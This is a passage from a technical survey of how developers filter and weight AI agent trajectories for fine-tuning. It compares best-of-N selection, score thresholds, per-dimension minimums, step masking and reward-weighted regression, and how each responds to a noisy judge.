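| Selection | KL divergence | Mean true quality | Share of attempts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 25% |
| Top 25% | 1.39 | 0.90 | 25% |
| Best of 10 | 1.40 | 1.09 | 10% |
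| Top 10% | 2.30 | 1.24 | 10% |

When both methods keep the same share of attempts, a percentage cutoff gives higher quality than best-of-N, because best-of-N must keep a winner from each weak batch and discards good runners-up from strong ones. Best-of-N gives higher quality when both methods move the policy equally far from the old one, as measured by KL divergence. For example, best of 10 moves the policy about as far as a top-25% cutoff but gains more quality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small KL divergence is desirable because it suggests that the model keeps most of its other abilities.

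Beirami's group also showed that $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which many papers had used as the exact divergence, is an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when no two outputs have the same score and each output is so improbable that N draws almost never repeat one. Long trajectories easily meet the second condition, but coarse scores violate the first because they give different outputs the same score.

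Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Its divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The same calculation applies to a pass/fail judge that accepts half of all attempts. Best-of-4 then moves the policy by 0.46 instead of the 0.64 the formula gives, because all passing attempts tie and one is chosen at random.

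The methods differ more when the divergence is measured in the other direction, from the old policy to the new. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of $N - 1 - \log N$ for best-of-N, or 6.7 at N = 10. For a hard threshold the divergence is infinite, because in this idealised picture the new policy gives zero probability to low-scoring attempts that the old one sometimes makes, whereas best-of-N only makes them rare.

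Under the idealised judge, a larger N always improves true quality, but with a real judge it may not. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment with 25% label noise in which results got worse once N passed 16. That experiment selected answers at inference time and did not train on them, but a policy that imitated the selected answers would copy the same mistakes. Normally distributed errors cannot produce such a decline, which requires the very highest scores to go disproportionately to outputs the judge has misread.

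*Vela* (2026), from the AllSpark Team, combines several of these rules. Its tasks involve predicting and explaining people's behaviour from social media records. A 35-billion-parameter model first answers each task four times with its extended reasoning switched off, and the pipeline keeps tasks with a mean score between 0.2 and 0.8. A generating model then makes four attempts at each remaining task with reasoning switched on. The pipeline keeps only the highest-scoring attempt, and only if it beats the task's earlier mean. About 75,000 of 100,000 tasks survive both steps.

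The last condition is easy to meet. If the four new attempts were no better than the four old answers, and all eight scores came from the same normal distribution, the best new attempt would still beat the old mean about 89% of the time. With a stronger generator, the condition should reject even less. So most of the filtering probably comes from choosing the best of four attempts and removing very easy and very hard tasks.

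### How a global threshold fills the set with easy tasks

When all tasks share a single score threshold, each task contributes trajectories to the training set in proportion to its acceptance rate. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 attempts at each of three tasks and filters them with the judge that accepts 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones.

| Task | Good attempts | Accepted | Share of training set | Good among accepted |
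|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 760 | 54% | 95% |
| Medium | 30% | 410 | 29% | 66% |
| Hard | 5% | 235 | 17% | 19% |

The tasks had equal shares before filtering, but the easy task now makes up more than half of the set. The hard task's 17% share overstates how much good data it contributes, because most of its kept trajectories are false positives. Only 45 of the 1,035 good trajectories, or about 4%, come from the hard task.

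Tasks with more trajectories have more influence on the model, because it shares its parameters between tasks and sees a limited number of examples. The imbalance in trajectory counts would be harmless if the model imitated the data perfectly, since it would then fit each task separately.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the imbalance in MetaMathQA, a widely used set of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original set. After an answer-key filter, 51.1% of the problems at that level had no solution left, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the training samples. The paper found the bias much weaker on simple school mathematics, where models quickly find a correct solution to most problems.

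Agent datasets have the same structure. In *Marathoner*, the three agent programs produced 14,159, 13,583 and 13,078 successful attempts at the same 53,000 tasks. A task appears once for each program that solved it, so tasks that none solved are missing. These make up between 23% and 73% of the tasks, depending on how much the successes overlap.

Discarded attempts can contain useful steps. When Slinko and colleagues examined 20 trajectories by hand, at most 24% of the steps in the unresolved ones were mistakes. A threshold on the final result discards the sound steps along with the mistakes, and on hard tasks it discards most of the data.

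A filter that requires complete success also favours short tasks over long ones, even when the individual stages are equally easy. An agent that completes each of five stages with probability 0.8 completes all five 33% of the time.

One remedy is to cap the number of trajectories per task. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues sampled 30 attempts per task and found that training on at most two successes per task, preferring those that took fewer turns, worked slightly better than training on every success. But keeping only one success per task cut another of their datasets from 491 trajectories to 294 and led to a worse final model, which they attributed to the smaller dataset.

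Another remedy is to sample more where success is rare. Tong and colleagues tried two versions. One collected 40 correct solutions for every problem. The other collected a number proportional to the problem's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest. Both limited the number of attempts. With about 590,000 examples in each training set, both beat ordinary filtering on average over six mathematics benchmarks. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives every problem 2 attempts, those without a correct answer 10 more, and those still unsolved another 100.

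These results come from mathematics with answer keys, and a noisy judge would weaken them. In the illustration, collecting 40 accepted trajectories for the hard task would yield about 8 good and 32 bad ones. If the model cannot solve a problem, a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts would still accept at least one of 112 attempts about 68% of the time. Extra sampling restores the balance between tasks but doesn't raise the precision of the accepted hard-task data. A developer who samples hard tasks more needs a lower false-positive rate on them than on other tasks.

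Some pipelines instead drop tasks at both extremes. *SWE-Master* (2026) excludes software tasks that every attempt or no attempt solved and keeps the rest. This removes the easiest tasks, but the training set still lacks the hardest ones. With a noisy judge, some impossible tasks also get through. If the judge accepts 20% of bad attempts, four failed attempts at a task will look like a mixture of success and failure 59% of the time.

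### When a high average hides a failure

A threshold on a total can accept a trajectory that failed at something essential. In Ding's example, an agent that scored 5, 5 and 1 passes the threshold of 3.5 with a total of 3.8, which implies a weight of 0.3 on reasoning, the dimension it failed. With equal weights it would still pass, at 3.67.

Ding's solution is a separate minimum $\theta_j$ for the average score $\bar{s}_j$ on each dimension:

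$$\text{accept } \tau \iff \bar{s}_j \ge \theta_j \ \text{ for every dimension } j$$

A minimum score of 3 for reasoning rejects the example. If the threshold on the total is set to the weighted average of the minimums, any trajectory that meets every minimum also passes the threshold, but a trajectory can pass the threshold without meeting every minimum.

A high enough threshold on the total can prevent such masking, contrary to Ding's stronger claim that none can, because each score is capped at 5. If reasoning has a weight of 0.3, a trajectory that scores below 3 on reasoning totals less than 4.4 even with 5 on every other dimension, so a threshold of 4.4 would exclude it. But that threshold would also reject a good trajectory that scored 4 on every dimension. Separate minimums avoid this loss, which is a good enough reason to use them.

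Setting a minimum score for each dimension gives the judge more chances to reject good work. If a good trajectory passes each of five minimums with probability 0.95, and the judge's errors on them are independent, it passes all five only 77% of the time.

Ding compared the filters on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of a better and a worse trajectory, so the results may not carry over to SFT.

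| Filter | Pairs kept | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 21.7% |
| Top percentage | 80.0% | 23.4% |
| Absolute threshold | 72.3% | 24.0% |
| Minimum per dimension | 61.5% | 27.8% |
| All filters combined | 47.2% | 26.9% |

The gap between the top-percentage filter and the absolute threshold is too small to mean much on a benchmark of 812 tasks. Per-dimension minimums have a larger advantage, but each filter kept a different share of the data, so part of that advantage could come from the filter's strictness rather than from treating the dimensions separately. A cleaner comparison would set the threshold on the total score so that it also kept 61.5% of the pairs.

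## Does stricter filtering produce better agents?

Choosing trajectories by a good quality score produces better agents if the training set stays the same size. In three experiments, agents trained on successful trajectories selected by score beat agents trained on ordinary successes by about 3 to 8 percentage points. But a stricter filter usually leaves a smaller training set, which can cancel the benefit. Ding's comparison of filters, for example, can't separate the effect of trajectory quality from the effect of training set size. All the results in this section come from SFT on trajectories that developers collected before training, not from online reinforcement learning.

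### Choosing among successes at equal size

Wu and colleagues used ClawTrack's step-by-step process grader to choose training data. They ran three strong models on tasks from three existing benchmarks and collected 20,415 trajectories. About 7,200 of these reached the correct outcome and had an average process score of at least 0.65, and they used the top 5,000 as the filtered training set. The control set was 5,000 trajectories chosen at random from those with correct outcomes. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on each set with identical settings, then gave each model three tries at 229 ClawTrack tasks.

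| Model size | Tasks passed at least once, untrained | Random 5,000 | Filtered 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 26 | 34 | 44 |
| 30 billion | 44 | 57 | 73 |
| 80 billion | 52 | 67 | 86 |

(The paper prints these figures without a unit. They must be counts, because 86% would put the largest model well above Claude Opus 4.7, which leads the benchmark at 76.4%.)

The comparison is partly circular because a pass requires a process score of at least 0.60 from the same grader that chose the training data. The separate task score, which measures only the result, is better evidence. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the task score was 0.326 after training on the random set and 0.410 after training on the filtered set, and the larger models showed similar gaps. At every size, the gap was about twice what the random set had added to the untrained model, so the filtered data seem to have improved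 results as well as working style. Some doubt remains because WildClawBench supplied both training trajectories and some of the test tasks, and the filter may have changed its share of the training set.

A test suite that plays no part in the selection score avoids the circularity. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, used one to compare coding trajectories that had all passed their own tests. Their quality score needs no language-model judge. It is a weighted average of up to seven measures that a script computes from the event log:

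$$\text{score}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, s_c(\tau)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

where $s_c$ is the value of measure $c$, $w_c$ its weight, and the sums skip measures that don't apply to the trajectory. The largest weight, 0.30, goes to a measure of how much less varied the tool outputs become during the run, on the theory that a focused search produces narrower outputs. The next largest, 0.25, goes to how often the agent's stated intention matches its next action. The rest cover the range of files it touches, the timing of its first real edit, its variety of tool use, its reaction to errors, and faults such as repeating a failed command.

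Each training set contained 1,024 trajectories drawn from 38,382 eligible successes, and the sets had similar coverage of tasks and code repositories. A 30-billion-parameter coding model was fine-tuned on each set using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

| Training set (1,024 trajectories each) | SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.4% |
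| Lowest scores | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| High scores, matched to the random set's lengths | 27.0% |
| Highest scores | 27.6% |
| Chosen by a GPT-4o judge | 28.4% |

These selections were equally strict, each keeping 2.7% of the eligible pool, but their results ranged from 21.8% to 28.4%. The criterion matters more than the strictness. A strict filter with a poor criterion can be worse than no filter. When Li's group removed the intention-matching measure and selected again, the resulting model resolved only 23.0%, fewer than the model trained on random successes.

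These differences come from one training run per set. The agent trained on the highest-scoring set solved 14 more of the 500 tasks than the one trained on the random set. Some of that gap could be luck, although the low-scoring set's poor result makes it less likely that all of it is. The evidence that selection helps most on hard tasks is much weaker. The solve rates there were 6.7% and 2.2%, which are consistent with solving three tasks and one task out of 45.

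In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a judge earlier, while the agent was still working. At each step, a 36-billion-parameter model proposed several actions, and the judge chose which one to execute based on four rubrics: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning from earlier evidence, and avoiding errors. The pipeline kept the finished trajectory only if it passed the tests. The control used ordinary sampling and filtered trajectories by the tests alone. Every training set had 500 trajectories.

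On SWE-bench Verified, the model resolved 28.0% of tasks before training and 36.6% after training on the control set. Judge-guided data raised this to 39.3% with three candidates per step and 42.6% with five. When the judge instead compared whole segments, the model resolved 40.5% with five-step segments and 40.2% with seven-step segments.

These gains come from more than filtering. The judge's prompt included the reference patch, so the judge could steer the agent towards the right file and into trajectories that ordinary sampling would rarely produce. The experiment shows that better trajectories make better training data, but it didn't test the effect of raising a threshold on existing trajectories.

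All three studies removed failures with a separate check on the outcome, and used the quality score only to choose among successes or to guide the agent towards better ones. A developer who has only a judge is in a weaker position, because some failures will pass even a strict threshold.

### Better data or twice as much?

*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) varied the selection rule and the amount of data. The pool had 67,074 software trajectories, of which 32,161 had resolved their task. Han scored the resolved ones with rules for efficiency and style, such as how rarely the agent repeated an action that had just failed. Han trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in 16 configurations, with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 trajectories each.

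Models of this size resolve about 1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, too few to compare training sets. Han therefore measured the loss on held-out trajectories, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what the recorded agent wrote.

Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 trajectories cut the loss by about 12.7%. Choosing the highest-scoring trajectories instead of random ones cut it by less than 1% at both sizes. At 2,000 trajectories, selection cut it by a statistically significant 3.6% (p = 0.016). Han takes this as a sign that selection becomes more useful at larger scales.

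But the main test set consisted of held-out trajectories in the top 10% by the same quality score. The results were different on two other test sets, one random and one from the bottom 10%.

| Training set | Loss on top-scoring test set | Loss on random test set | Loss on lowest-scoring test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 500 | 0.4737 | 0.4875 | 0.5232 |
| Highest-scoring 500 | 0.4704 | 0.4878 | 0.5260 |
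| Lowest-scoring 500 | 0.4869 | 0.4916 | 0.5185 |
| Random 2,000 | 0.3871 | 0.3939 | 0.4190 |
| Highest-scoring 2,000 | 0.3732 | 0.3943 | 0.4269 |

On the random test set, the two models trained on 2,000 trajectories perform almost equally (0.3939 against 0.3943). On the lowest-scoring test set, the one trained on selected data is 1.9% worse. The model trained on the 500 lowest-scoring trajectories also predicts low-scoring ones better than the other two 500-trajectory models do. Each model does best on the kind of trajectory it trained on, as expected from SFT. The 3.6% advantage therefore shows that selection moved the model towards a style the score favours, and isn't evidence of a better agent.

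The evidence for an effect of volume is stronger. Doubling the training set from 500 to 1,000 random trajectories cut the loss by 12 to 13% on all three test sets. Part of this reduction may come from longer training. Han made two passes over the data in batches of eight, so doubling the data also doubled the number of weight updates, from 125 to 250.

Loss is also a weak proxy for task success. None of Han's 16 trained models wrote correctly formatted tool calls, so they would need outside help with formatting before they could work as agents. Training on 500 resolved trajectories did no better than training on 500 randomly sampled ones, which could include failures. Failed and successful attempts can look much alike as text, so a model can learn to predict an agent's writing from either.

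### What a strict filter throws away

A strict threshold on success leaves few examples from hard tasks and can also remove useful material from easier ones. Length limits often exclude long attempts before anyone scores them. Li and colleagues applied eligibility rules, including a limit of 32,768 tokens, that removed three quarters of the 155,144 successes. They note that the excluded long trajectories may contain useful recoveries from errors. In Han's dataset, the average resolved trajectory had 47,171 tokens, but the training context held 32,768, so a typical run didn't fit in full. Huang and colleagues stopped attempts after 20 steps when collecting their first training sets, then raised the limit to 50 for a stronger model because it usually needed more than 20.

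A preference for tidy trajectories can also remove examples of recovery. To measure how agents react to errors, Li's group averaged two quantities over each error followed by another action:

$$d_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{1}[a_{t+1} \ne a_t] + J(F_t, F_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the type of action at the error and $a_{t+1}$ is the type of the next action. The first term is 1 if the two types differ and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is the share of all files touched in the two steps that were touched in only one of them. An agent that repeats the same type of action on the same files scores 0.

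The highest-scoring training set averaged 0.826 on this measure, but the model trained on it averaged 0.192 on the test tasks, compared with 0.267 for the model trained on random successes. One possible reason is that tidy runs contain few errors, and so few examples of recovery. The model trained on the highest-scoring set still resolved more tasks and used fewer steps (about 51 against 58), so any loss of recovery skill did not outweigh the other gains on this benchmark.

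Filtering by success also discards the sound steps in failed attempts. In the dataset that Slinko and colleagues used, it had removed about 61% of the trajectories. Training on 5,000 failures alone raised the student's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 27.7%, only 3.2 points below the rate after training on 5,000 successes.

### Dropping the mistakes and keeping the rest

Slinko's group built on this result with *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, which filters individual steps inside failed trajectories. A critic model reads the whole trajectory in one call and labels each step good, unnecessary, mistake or recover. Training then leaves the mistakes out of the loss:

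$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t m_{i,t} \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid \tau_{i,<t})$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is 0 if the critic labelled step $t$ of trajectory $i$ a mistake and 1 otherwise. The masked step stays in the context that the model reads before later steps.

Suppose an agent repairing the date parser edits the wrong file, sees a test fail and undoes the edit. Masking removes the wrong edit from the loss, but the model still learns to undo such an edit when one appears in its history. Cutting the trajectory at the first mistake would lose the recovery, and deleting only the mistake would make the agent appear to undo an edit it never made.

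| Training set | Trajectories | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 5,000 | 27.7% |
| Failures and successes | 10,000 | 28.5% |
| Failures, mistakes masked | 5,000 | 29.7% |
| Successes | 5,000 | 30.9% |
| Successes, plus failures with mistakes masked | 10,000 | 32.2% |

Each figure is an average over seven runs. The clearest comparisons use the same trajectories with and without masking. Masking added 2.0 points when the training set contained only failures and 3.7 points when it also contained successes, the gain that Slinko and colleagues emphasise. Masking helped even though the critic missed most of the harmful steps when checked against human labels.

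The 1.3-point gain over training on successes alone is harder to interpret, because the larger set had twice as many trajectories. Another 5,000 successes might have helped as much or more. Masked failures would be most useful on hard tasks, where a developer may not have another 5,000 successes.

The method's critic can also be more or less strict. A lenient critic leaves mistakes in the training data, while a severe one masks so many useful steps that little remains of the failed trajectories. Slinko's group suggests adjusting the critic's prompt for each dataset, or asking the critic for a confidence score and thresholding the score.

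*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (CodeArts Model Team, 2026) selects whole segments of trajectories. A simple statistical model first discards unpromising trajectories. A judge then divides the rest into subtasks, scores each from 1 to 10, and keeps the best for training, including good segments from trajectories with low overall scores. The team trained on 752 selected Python examples and compared the result with filtering by outcome alone.

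| Model size | Untrained | Filtered by outcome | Selected segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 26.6% | 34.4% | 43.4% |
| 106 billion | 42.2% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| 230 billion | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| 355 billion | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% |

Segment selection gave higher success rates on SWE-bench Verified at every model size, by 9 points for the smallest model and by 3 to 4 for the two largest. But the method changes how long the examples are and which tokens count towards the loss, as well as which trajectories it uses, so the gain can't all be attributed to stricter selection.

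A developer can also keep failed trajectories whole and train on them less often. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, did this for agents that operate phones and websites. GPT-4o rated each trajectory from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence, using its list of step-by-step instructions and the last three screenshots. Training then drew trajectory $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{R_i}{\sum_k R_k}$$

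where $R_i$ is its rating. A trajectory rated 5 appears five times as often as one rated 1. If the five ratings were equally common, the lowest-rated fifth would still supply about 7% of the training examples, so this is a mild preference for quality.

The ablation compared this graded sampling scheme with equal sampling and with keeping only complete trajectories. Graded sampling helped most on tasks where the agent had to plan from a general instruction. Keeping only complete trajectories helped slightly on those tasks but hurt performance when the instructions spelled out each step. An unfinished run can still contain many correct taps and text entries, so discarding it removes examples of those actions from the training data. The complete-only set was also smaller, so the ablation doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of data quantity.

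### When strictness pays and when volume does

A simple model shows how the trade-off depends on the size of the pool. Suppose a developer has $N$ trajectories and keeps a share $k$ of them. The trained agent's error is roughly

$$E(k) = B(k) + C\,(kN)^{-\alpha}$$

$B(k)$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of that quality, and the second term is the error added by having only $kN$ examples, where $C$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. A stricter filter lowers the first term if the score tracks true quality, but it always raises the second.

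In an invented example with $C = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, keeping only the top tenth of 1,000 trajectories raises the second term from 0.032 to 0.100. Better quality then has to reduce the error by at least 0.068 to compensate. With 100,000 trajectories, the required reduction is only 0.007, which is why a large pool can support a much stricter filter. Pan's group started with a small pool and got a worse model after cutting it from 491 trajectories to 294.

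The equal-size experiments hold the training set size $kN$ fixed, so they measure only the effect of quality. Their results can help a developer choose which 1,000 or 5,000 trajectories to use when computing power limits the training set. None of the three experiments included a model trained on all the available successes, so they don't show whether a developer with enough computing power to train on everything should still discard some trajectories.

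The starting model matters too. A model that can barely operate the tools learns a great deal from almost any competent trajectory, as the jump from 7.0% to 27.7% after training on failures alone shows. At that stage, adding trajectories helps more than filtering strictly, but only up to a point. In *OS-Genesis*, scores on a phone-task benchmark rose with more trajectories and then levelled off.

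Strong models seem to gain little from training on ordinary successes. Huang's group repeated their experiment with a version of their model that already resolved 48.0% of tasks. Training on test-filtered trajectories lowered this to 46.8%, while training on judge-guided ones raised it to 50.6%. In the CodeArts team's experiment, the two largest models lost 1 to 2 points with outcome filtering and gained about 2 with selected segments. Each drop is small enough to be noise, and Huang's group treats theirs as noise. But outcome filtering lowered the scores of all three models, perhaps because a model that already handles the tools well has little to learn from an average success.

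A developer can find out whether data quality or dataset size matters more by training two models at each of a few thresholds. One model trains on every trajectory that passes, and the other trains on a random subset of those trajectories, with the subset size held constant across thresholds. The evaluation should use outcomes that were not used in the selection score. If the strictest threshold gives the best results with equal-sized subsets but not with all passing trajectories, the score is useful and the pool is too small for that threshold.

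## How does continuous reward weighting work, and how does it respond to noise?

In continuous weighting, a trajectory's weight is usually an exponential function of its score. This follows from maximising the expected score while limiting how far the policy moves. If the judge's random errors are equally large on average for all trajectories, they don't lower the average quality of the weighted data, but they concentrate training on fewer trajectories. If the errors are larger for some kinds of trajectory, exponential weighting gives those kinds more weight. Direct comparisons with filtering have given mixed results.

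### From a reward objective to training weights

Suppose a developer wants a high average score on task $x$ but doesn't trust the judge enough to let the policy move anywhere the score leads. A standard compromise is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[s(\tau)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

where $s(\tau)$ is the judge's score and the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the old policy. To find the best policy, define

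$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)\, e^{s(\tau)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_\tau \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)\, e^{s(\tau)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $s(\tau) = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{old}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. $\pi^*$ has the same form as the result of filtering, with $e^{s/\beta}$ in place of the acceptance probability.

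The developer can fit $\pi^*$ by SFT on the old policy's trajectories, giving trajectory $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\beta}}{Z(x_i)}$$

Researchers call this *reward-weighted regression*. The table applies it to the five attempts at the date parser. The last column is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much statistical information. The usual formula is $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$.

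| β | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 23% | 23% | 16% | 12% | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 51% | 24% | 22% | 3% | 1% | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1.2 |

As $\beta$ grows, the weights become equal and the method becomes SFT on all attempts. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring attempt and the method becomes best-of-N selection.

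$\beta$ has the same units as the score, so a value of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. A smaller $\beta$ amplifies judge errors, because an error of $\epsilon$ in a trajectory's score multiplies its weight by $\exp(\epsilon/\beta)$. Overrating a trajectory by 0.1 multiplies its weight by 1.6 at $\beta = 0.2$ and by 7.4 at $\beta = 0.05$.

Many implementations leave out $Z(x)$, which lets easy tasks dominate. At $\beta = 0.2$, an attempt that scores 0.9 on an easy task gets 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.3 on a hard task. Subtracting a *baseline* $b(x)$, such as the task's mean score, divides every weight on that task by $e^{b(x)/\beta}$. This changes the balance between tasks but not the relative weights of attempts at the same task. The drawback is that a task on which every attempt failed now counts about as much as one on which most succeeded.

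### Filtering as a bound on expected reward

A different derivation leads to weights equal to the reward itself. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the expected reward with no KL penalty and rewrite it as an average over the old policy's trajectories:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\, R(\tau)\right]$$

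Any positive number $u$ satisfies $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio of probabilities gives, for rewards that are never negative,

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[R(\tau) \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is SFT with each trajectory weighted by its reward. When the reward is 1 for accepted trajectories and 0 for the rest, this is ordinary SFT on the accepted trajectories. Training on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective.

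The bound is exact when the two policies are equal and loosens as they diverge. If the new policy produces a trajectory three times as often as the old one, the ratio is 3, but the bound counts it as 2.1. A ratio of 10 counts as only 3.3. The bound therefore undervalues large moves towards good behaviour.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) compares filtering (SFT on accepted attempts) with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, when rewards are 1 or 0. At the start of training, when the attempts come from the current policy, the two gradients point in the same direction, and REINFORCE's equals the SFT gradient multiplied by the share of attempts accepted. If 200 of 1,000 attempts pass, a REINFORCE step is a fifth the size of an SFT step at the same learning rate.

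Qin and Springenberg propose two changes to plain filtering. Their *quality sampling* sets several thresholds and counts a trajectory once for each threshold it passes, so the best ones appear several times in the training data. The other change adds *importance weights*, which are ratios of model probabilities and don't come from the judge:

$$\frac{q(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)}$$

Here $q$ is a slightly outdated copy of the policy being trained. Multiplying by this ratio weights the accepted trajectories as if $q$ had produced them, which tightens the bound.

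The paper's example is a choice between two levers. The left lever pays out half the time and the right lever always does. The old policy picks each equally often, so the right lever is twice as common among the rewarded attempts, and a policy trained on those attempts with SFT picks it two thirds of the time. This raises the average reward from 3/4 to 5/6, but no further. With importance weights, the odds in favour of the right lever can double again each time $q$ is updated to match the policy, until the policy always pulls the right lever.

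The same compounding would amplify a judge's mistakes. Suppose the levers are equally good but the judge accepts the left one 10% more often. One round of filtering makes the odds 1.1 to 1, which is nearly harmless. If $q$ caught up 24 times with no limit on the weights, the odds would be about 10 to 1. Unrestrained importance weights can also grow without bound or discard most of the data, which is why Qin and Springenberg limit the ratios.

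They trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. It solved 66.7% of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for an earlier model that used ordinary SFT on the same traces, a difference of three problems. Gemini wrote the traces and its probabilities were unavailable, so the ratios used the untrained student in place of the old policy. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) ran the method as a baseline and reports that it trained about as stably as the method that paper proposes, but ended with lower performance.

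### What equal noise does to the weights

Return to the idealised judge with score $s = q + \varepsilon$, where true quality $q$ is a standard normal variable and the independent error $\varepsilon$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. The exponential weight splits into two factors:

$$e^{s/\beta} = e^{q/\beta}\, e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$$

The error factor has the same average at every level of quality, so it cancels out of the weighted mean quality, which is $1/\beta$ regardless of the amount of noise.

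The noise shows up in the effective sample size instead. As a share of the dataset, it is

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-(1+\sigma^2)/\beta^2}$$

| β | Weighted mean quality | Effective share, no noise | Effective share, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 78% | 61% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 37% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8% | 0.03% |

At $\beta = 1$, noise as large as the real differences in quality cuts the effective size of a 10,000-trajectory dataset from about 3,700 to 1,350. At $\beta = 0.5$, the same noise leaves an effective size of three. These are large-sample values. A real dataset would rarely contain the extreme scores that the formula depends on, so its weighted mean quality would usually fall short of 2. Effective sample size is also only a rough guide to how well a neural network will learn from the data.

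With noisy scores, a threshold gives higher mean quality than exponential weights at the same effective share of the data. Keeping the top 13.5% of the noisy scores, which matches the effective share at $\beta = 1$, gives a mean quality of 1.14, compared with 1.00 for exponential weights. Without noise, the effective share is 37% and the two methods are nearly equal (1.02 against 1.00). Noise widens the gap because exponential weights put much of their weight on the very highest scores, which noise makes less reliable.

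A hybrid does better than both in this model. If the developer drops every trajectory that scores below about 1.05 and weights the rest by how far their scores exceed that cutoff, the effective share is again 13.5% and the mean quality is 1.22.

Exponential weights do better than a threshold when the constraint is how far the policy moves, because they give the highest expected score for a given KL divergence from the old policy. With $\sigma = 1$, a threshold that keeps the top quarter of trajectories has a divergence of 1.39 and a mean quality of 0.90, while exponential weights with the same divergence reach a mean quality of 1.18. But their effective sample size is only about 6% of the data, so the developer would need roughly four times as many trajectories to match the threshold's.

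### Noisier trajectories get more weight

The calculation so far gives every trajectory the same amount of noise. Judges are less accurate on long trajectories, so a real dataset will probably mix reliable scores with unreliable ones. Averaging the weight over the error, for a trajectory of quality $q$ with noise $\sigma$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w \mid q] = \exp\!\left(\frac{q}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(q + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}\Big)\right)$$

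Noise therefore acts like a bonus of $\sigma^2/2\beta$ on the score, because an error that raises a score increases the weight by more than an equal error in the other direction reduces it.

At $\beta = 0.5$, noise with $\sigma = 1$ multiplies the average weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4, at every quality level. If half the dataset consists of short attempts that the judge scores without noise, half consists of long attempts scored with this much noise, and the two halves are equally good, the long attempts get 88% of the training weight. They would still get half if they were one standard deviation worse on average.

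Most of this extra weight comes from a few trajectories whose scores happen to be far too high. Only 2.3% of the noisy trajectories have an error above 2, but they carry half of the noisy group's total weight. Two datasets scored by the same judge could therefore train quite different policies, depending on which trajectories happened to be overrated.

Thresholds above the average also favour noisy trajectories, but less strongly, because each accepted trajectory counts once, however high its score. A cutoff at 1.81 accepts 10% of attempts whose scores have noise of $\sigma = 1$, almost three times the 3.5% it accepts when scores are noise-free.

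### Caps, linear weights and ranks

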